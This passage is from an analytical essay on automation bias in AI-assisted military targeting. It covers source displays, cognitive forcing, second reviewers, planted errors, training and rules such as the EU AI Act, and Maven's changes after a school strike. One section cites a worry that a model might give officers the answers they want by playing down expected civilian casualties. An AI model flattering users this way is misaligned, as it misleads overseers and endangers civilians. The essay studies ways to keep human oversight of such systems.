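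None of the 35 studies appears to test a warning about shared sources. The closest is an experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, described by Romeo and Conti, in which 93 people used an AI dashboard to choose job candidates. Participants who saw a single matching score for each candidate checked less than those who saw separate scores for education, skills and personality, though their decisions were no worse. Telling people that the system could make mistakes led them to check more, while stressing their responsibility made no significant difference. Participants who checked more thoroughly tended to make better decisions, but this may be because careful people do both.

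Source labels can mislead too. "Updated 2025" may mean only that a clerk changed the file format that year. Retyping an old record, or paraphrasing it with a language model, can break the link to the original, so that the copy looks like a new source. Among the Israeli personnel described earlier, the gap in trust between AI and human intelligence narrowed when they were given more detail about the basis for a recommendation. This effect would be harmful if the details were wrong.

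### One recommendation shown two ways

Suppose a system recommends striking a warehouse called Building 17. The building and all the figures are invented, and the probabilities come from the earlier example of three panels and one old record.

| | Bare display | Display with sources |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Strike (priority 4 of 212) | Strike (priority 4 of 212) |
| Chance that the building is military | 93% | 36%, because all three marks below share one source |
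| Site list | Military depot | Military depot, entered in 2014, last checked by a person in 2016 |
| Label on satellite image | Military | Military, copied from the site list |
| Written summary | "Active storage site" | "Active storage site", based only on the site list |
| Latest image | Not shown | Three weeks old, and nobody has reviewed it |

On the bare display, an officer sees a high score and three marks that agree, and has no obvious reason to look further. The other display gives the same recommendation but also shows that it depends on one old record and that a recent picture is available.

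Opening that picture could settle the matter. Suppose a playground is 20 times as likely at a civilian site as at a military one, and missile launchers are 20 times as likely at a military site. If the picture shows a playground, the odds that the building is military fall from 5:9 to 5:180, a chance of about 3 percent. If it shows missile launchers, the odds rise to 100:9, or about 92 percent, just above the 91 percent an officer would need before striking if a wrongful strike were ten times as bad as a missed opportunity.

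A good system would also withdraw a recommendation that had only a 36 percent chance of being right. The recommendation stays in the example to show how much the display alone can change. Maven's rankings of strike options would not help here, because they only compare ways of hitting a target someone has already chosen.

The fuller display takes longer to read, and a commander with 212 items will not read every line. Designers could show the warning only when a record is older than a set limit or when all the marks share a source. But if 180 of the 212 items carried a warning, users would soon learn to click past it. The 36 percent also depends on someone's estimate of how informative a site record is, and any error in that estimate will carry over into the display.

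### Confidence scores and explanations

A confidence score helps only if it is accurate for the task at hand. An army can check this in exercises, but with 100 recommendations scored at 90 percent, it could estimate how often such recommendations are right only to within about six percentage points either way.

Even an accurate score may not change what people do. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* tested clinicians with a diagnostic tool. They were right 62.5 percent of the time when the tool suggested the correct diagnosis and 40 percent when it suggested a wrong one. They also tended to feel more confident with the tool on, whether or not its suggestion was right, though the difference fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The developers plan to display the model's certainty beside its suggestions, but it is not yet known whether this will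 help.

Explanations have a worse record, because a reason can persuade people of a wrong answer as easily as a right one. Romeo and Conti describe a study in which 92 radiologists read mammograms with heatmaps, coloured patches that mark where the AI has found something. The heatmaps improved accuracy when the AI was right, but encouraged the doctors to diagnose disease that wasn't there when it was wrong, probably because they focused on the coloured areas and neglected the rest. In other studies, long explanations overloaded people, and very short ones were especially misleading when the AI was wrong.

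Explanations seem to help when checking them is easier than doing the task alone. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only under that condition. The task was solving mazes, where anyone can trace a highlighted route and see whether it runs into a wall. Users can't check a paragraph on why Building 17 is "consistent with military storage" in the same way, but a link to the latest picture would let them check the claim. *AI Watchdog* also mentions a tool that helped users check and steer the results of data analysis by splitting the work into steps and assumptions they could edit.

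### Recording a view before seeing the advice

Designers have had more success with cognitive forcing, which makes the user think before accepting the system's advice. In the simplest version, the user records an answer before seeing the system's. The user can then compare the two, and anyone who changes their answer has to do so knowingly.

In the best-known test, by Buçinca and colleagues in 2021, 199 people chose substitutes for ingredients in meals. Some had to answer before seeing the AI's advice, ask for the advice or wait for it. Others saw the advice at once, with an explanation or a statement of the AI's uncertainty. According to Romeo and Conti, both groups did about equally well when the AI was right, but the first group relied significantly less on wrong advice.

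*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes another experiment, in which 150 people in Spain decided whether defendants were guilty. Some judged the case before seeing the AI's mistaken assessment, and others saw the assessment first. Romeo and Conti report that those who saw it first were significantly more likely to agree with it. Because the AI's advice was wrong, the experiment shows little about what people lose by sticking to their own view when the AI is right.

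That loss can be substantial. In a study of 12 radiologists and 44 cardiologists, also in the review, doctors made better diagnoses overall when they saw the AI's advice first, although wrong advice then influenced them more. Doctors who judged first sometimes clung to their own opinion when the AI's advice contradicted it and became complacent when the advice matched. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 participants assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs were especially ineffective among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

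Whether users should record their own view before seeing the advice depends on how accurate the system is. Suppose that users who see the advice first correct 20 percent of its errors and override 1 percent of its correct answers. Suppose also that recording their own view first makes them more independent, so they correct 50 percent of the errors but override 5 percent of the correct answers.

| Accuracy of the system alone | User sees the advice first | User records a view first |
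|---|---|---|
| 70% | 75.3% | 81.5% |
| 95% | 95.1% | 92.8% |

On these figures, recording a view before seeing the advice helps with the weaker system but hurts with the stronger one. It can help with the stronger system too if some errors are more serious than others. If that system recommends only strikes, and a wrongful strike does ten times the harm of a missed opportunity, recording a view first reduces the harm from about 41 units per 100 recommendations to about 30. An army might therefore require the procedure for strikes but not for supply routes.

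Recording a judgement before seeing the system's works less well for commanders, because everything they know about a target may have come through the same system. A general who writes "probably a depot" after looking at a map where the target is labelled "depot" has not formed an independent view. It works better for an analyst who can study the video before software labels it. Staff should also record their views before the general speaks, because they may defer to the general's view if they hear it first.

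Users also dislike being slowed down. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. Users in a busy headquarters would probably start typing "agree" into the box without considering the advice. Still, an honest record of users' views before and after they see the advice would give the army one of the measures of deference to the AI that it now lacks.

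### Second reviewers

A second reviewer helps most when they work from different evidence than the first. Suppose the first reviewer reads a summary and catches 60 of 100 bad recommendations. A second, equally good reviewer who reads the original sources might catch 24 of the remaining 40, for a total of 84. But if the second reviewer reads the same summary, and 30 of those 40 errors can't be detected from it, they would catch only six of the other ten at the same rate, for a total of 66.

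The second reviewer should therefore start from the original image or report, without seeing the recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. This takes more time and needs people who can still do the job unaided. In the case of the Chinese ship, it would also have been of limited use to commanders unless someone had told them that a chatbot was involved.

Some reviewers can look for a particular kind of mistake. Specialists in civilian protection, for example, can check for risks to civilians that a system built to find targets may not assess. In 2022 the Pentagon launched a civilian-protection strategy that called for up-to-date maps of where civilians were and closer analysis of the risks before an attack. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). Current and former officials told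 Allam that it would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the following year, though this was an estimate.

Software can also act as the second reviewer. In medicine, for example, a doctor reads a scan unaided, and software then looks for anything the doctor missed. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, emergency specialists improved by 42.6 percentage points on subtle cases of collapsed lung. The study also cites evidence that junior doctors gain most from correct alerts and suffer most from wrong ones. In a military version, officers might choose targets first and software might then search for signs of civilians.

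### Planted errors

People become worse at spotting a problem when they rarely meet one. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for tools missed 7 percent of them when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in 100 did. Airports deal with this with software that inserts pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images of bags and records whether the screener notices.

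A headquarters could do the same with false recommendations. If ten of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, adding 42 false ones would make about one in 20 wrong. Reviewing the additions would take seven hours at ten minutes each. The staff would have more reason to stay alert, and their commander would learn how many errors they catch.

In a real war, however, an approved fake target could reach an aircraft if the software failed to remove it in time, so exercises and separate practice queues are much safer. Staff may also learn to recognise the planted errors by their style while still missing real ones, so the organisers need to copy mistakes the system has made. They should also plant omissions, such as a launcher the software left unmarked. Romeo and Conti cite research by Matzen and colleagues in which people found it harder to notice a target the AI had missed than a false alarm.

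### Time for the most serious cases

An AI's suggestion generally influences people less when they have more time. In one experiment in Romeo and Conti's review, 40 people estimated quantities and solved spatial puzzles. The AI's suggestion influenced them more when they had less time for the final decision, although they resisted it better on the puzzles. People who had longer to look before the AI answered trusted their own judgement more.

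*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) examined automation bias in pathology, where doctors examine tissue samples. In its purest form, the bias occurred in about 7 percent of cases, and time pressure did not make it more frequent. Time pressure may have made it more severe, however, because people in a hurry moved closer to the AI's wrong answers. The AI also seemed to offset some of the damage that time pressure did to unaided work, so taking it away from people in a hurry could make their decisions worse.

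A headquarters with limited time can give more of it to the decisions where a mistake would do the most harm. If it has 100 hours to review 1,000 targets, it can spend six minutes on each, or it can spend an hour on each of the 50 most sensitive and about three minutes on each of the rest.

But if whoever chooses the 50 uses only the labels in the target database, a school with an old military label will get three minutes. The choice should also depend on warning signs that don't come from the label, such as nearby homes, an old record or the lack of a recent picture.

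CSET advises commanders to set the time, place and context in which they authorise a decision-support system, and to be ready to change its settings as conditions and their tolerance for risk change. For example, a commander might allow automatic rankings for ships at sea but forbid them for buildings in a town, which is sensible if the commander has reliable test results for both environments.

### Training, and practice without the system

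Knowledge of the subject seems to protect people from over-trust better than a general warning about AI. Romeo and Conti report that among 210 nurses and doctors assessing wounds, those trained in wound care were less likely to agree with wrong advice. For a targeting officer, the equivalent would be learning to recognise a radar vehicle.

Expertise only partly protects against over-trust. In a study of 27 radiologists reading mammograms, wrong AI predictions cut accuracy from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among the least experienced and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among the most experienced. Inexperienced readers acted on more wrong advice, but all groups made similar numbers of omission errors, so experience did not help them notice what the AI had missed.

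The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests helping users form accurate expectations of how a system performs. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment with 116 people in which those who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors. Those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated it. A sales demonstration followed by a warning lecture may therefore work badly. Trainees probably need to see a realistic mixture of successes and failures from the start, and to be told the correct answer after each one. However, feedback intended to calibrate trust did not help 160 students managing simulated uncrewed vehicles.

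CSET recommends official qualifications for operators, with examinations for those involved in lethal operations, and regular recertification of their units. Units would share performance data with data scientists and testing experts. Each unit would have a "responsible AI officer", similar to a safety officer, to teach colleagues, record flaws and user mistakes, and report incidents to a higher authority. CSET bases this on existing military safety practice and cites no trial showing that it reduces bad decisions. An officer who reports to the commander using the system may hesitate to record the commander's mistakes.

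Frequent changes of model make certification harder. Under a Pentagon strategy of January 2026, units are supposed to get new models within 30 days of release. If the model changed every month and a unit recertified once a year, its certificate would apply to the current model for about one month in 12. One study in Romeo and Conti's review found that people tend to carry trust from one AI system to the next, which they seldom do with human colleagues. So officers who learned to rely on Claude may have trusted its replacements before learning where those models fail.

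Regular practice without the system could preserve skills and show how well staff perform on their own, but their answers need to be checked against a source independent of the system. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people classified simulated medical images with help from a biased AI, and continued to make its mistakes after the researchers removed it. Officers who learn from a flawed tool could likewise repeat its errors when they practise without it. Nobody yet knows how much unaided practice a commander would need, because the skill is difficult to measure and few people command a campaign often enough to provide a baseline.

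### A co-pilot that admits gaps and disagrees

Developers can also change how a co-pilot responds. If its newest evidence about a site dates from 2016, the first line of its answer should include that date. The co-pilot should also decline tasks that nobody has tested it on, or clearly mark them as untested. Probasco and colleagues worry about products that resemble an all-purpose "battle buddy", because a conversational interface and a wide range of tasks encourage people to use the system in ways that nobody has validated.

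Warnings can become automatic. If a model ends every answer with "this may be incomplete", the warning does not help the user tell a weak answer from a strong one. A warning is useful when it appears only if a fact is missing and specifies which one.

It is harder to design a system that will contradict its user. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, warn that a model might produce the answers officers want, for example by playing down expected civilian casualties that would complicate a mission. One simple precaution is to leave the officer's preference out of the question, which Parikh's experiments suggest would reduce needless agreement. An organisation could also have software estimate civilian casualties before anyone enters a preferred plan.

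A co-pilot could offer rival interpretations as well. For the truck with the folded mast, it might give the case for a radar vehicle and the case for a crane, then identify the observation that would distinguish them. Software can also criticise human conclusions. REASON, a US intelligence research programme that Probasco and colleagues mention, aims to improve analysts' arguments by evaluating and challenging their findings.

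A model's criticism of a plan is useful only if it identifies a fact or a gap in the argument that the staff had overlooked and can check. Fluent criticism is not necessarily evidence against the plan, because if a model can write an equally convincing case against every plan, good or bad, a commander can't use that case to judge this one. Giving each interpretation the same space can also make a 5 percent possibility look as likely as a 95 percent one.

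### Rules for weapons, and rules for advice

In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that policymakers should name the type of system they want to regulate, because criticisms of one type often don't apply to another. For example, much of the debate about military AI concerns weapons that choose their own targets, and a rule for those weapons can miss decision-support software, which only advises a person.

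Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, requires that weapon systems allow people to exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that it does not extend to software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They are largely right, because a separate platform such as Maven is not itself a weapon system. However, the 2023 version does cover semi-autonomous weapons that point out possible targets to an operator, so it can apply to a targeting aid built into a missile battery. The laws of war apply to any resulting strike, whether or not the directive covers the software.

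One proposal is for the Pentagon to update the directive so that a named person is accountable for each engagement involving AI-generated targets. Staff would have to review every such target carefully at each stage, keep readable records of the model's reasoning and submit the systems to legal review. Reviewing 1,000 targets at four stages, for ten minutes per stage, would take about 667 person-hours. Without enough people, reviewers could end up signing off quickly four times instead of once. The evidence that accountability alone makes people check more is also weak.

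American policy in 2026 has mostly favoured speed. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes a presidential memorandum of 5 June that called for the removal of "unnecessary barriers" and again required new models to be deployed within about a month. The memorandum also made reliability and control one of its four pillars, but assigned no office or funding to the work. Kane and Chaudhry argue that officers will learn to distrust and bypass a model whose weaknesses nobody has mapped, so rushed testing could cause under-trust as well as over-trust.

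International commitments are broader but weaker. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, calls on states to train the people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its limits and can reduce the risk of automation bias. It applies to military AI in general, including decision support, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. But it is not legally binding, sets no standard for the training and provides for no inspections.

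A UN expert group has included measures against automation bias in draft text on lethal autonomous weapons. The group works under a treaty on conventional weapons and was given a mandate to report to the treaty's 2026 review conference. The draft does not bind states, and it concerns weapons that can select and attack targets. Even a binding version might therefore not cover a system that recommends a target to a general.

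Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act has the most specific legal wording. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

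The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so Article 14 would not apply to a military targeting platform. It would also not cover many tools used by civilian leaders. The high-risk list includes software for hiring staff, but a chatbot that summarises policy papers for a minister would not normally count as high-risk. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for most of the listed uses.

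Rules can also require action after a failure. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article in Foreign Policy in Focus, objects that no American rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. A pause would prevent a repeat only if the same fault affected other targets, as could easily happen with an outdated database. A pause could also delay urgent strikes, so a workable rule might stop only those that depend on the suspect kind of record.

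### A second automated check after Minab

US Central Command changed its procedures after the strike on the school. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, describes dozens of changes to Maven that Central Command worked out with Palantir and the Pentagon office in charge of the system. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts decide whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command also added more public information to the process and strengthened the review of planned targets before strikes.

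These changes address the right problem. Public sources already showed that the site was a school, so checking the old record against them would have had a good chance of exposing the mistake. Asking another model whether the old record looked plausible would have been much less useful.

People may stop checking anything the software has not flagged. Suppose 50 of 1,000 targets have outdated records, and reviewers without an automated check catch 30 of the 50.

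| Automated check | Outdated targets missed if reviewers keep checking the rest | Outdated targets missed if reviewers check only flagged targets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | – |
| Catches 40% | 12 | 30 |
| Catches 80% | 4 | 10 |

If reviewers continue as before, either automated check reduces the number of mistakes. If they stop looking at unflagged targets, mistakes fall only if the software catches a larger share of the errors than the reviewers used to catch. The example assumes that reviewers correctly resolve every flag and that software and people miss errors independently. False alarms would also take up some of the reviewers' time.

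An automated checker can also rely too heavily on another tool. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) studies language models that look for security flaws in software with the help of a scanning program. It reports that the models defer to the scanner's evidence more in some circumstances than in others, and tests remedies borrowed from research on people, including showing where the evidence came from and making the model commit to an answer first. If Maven's new check deferred similarly to the database it was supposed to question, it would be of little use as a second opinion.

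Central Command has not published how many outdated records the new check finds, how often it raises false alarms or whether analysts still examine targets it passes. Central Command could learn all three by testing the system on old records with known errors. It also needs people to correct the records, because Maven cannot change outdated entries in the military's official databases and an error it flags today could return in a later target list.
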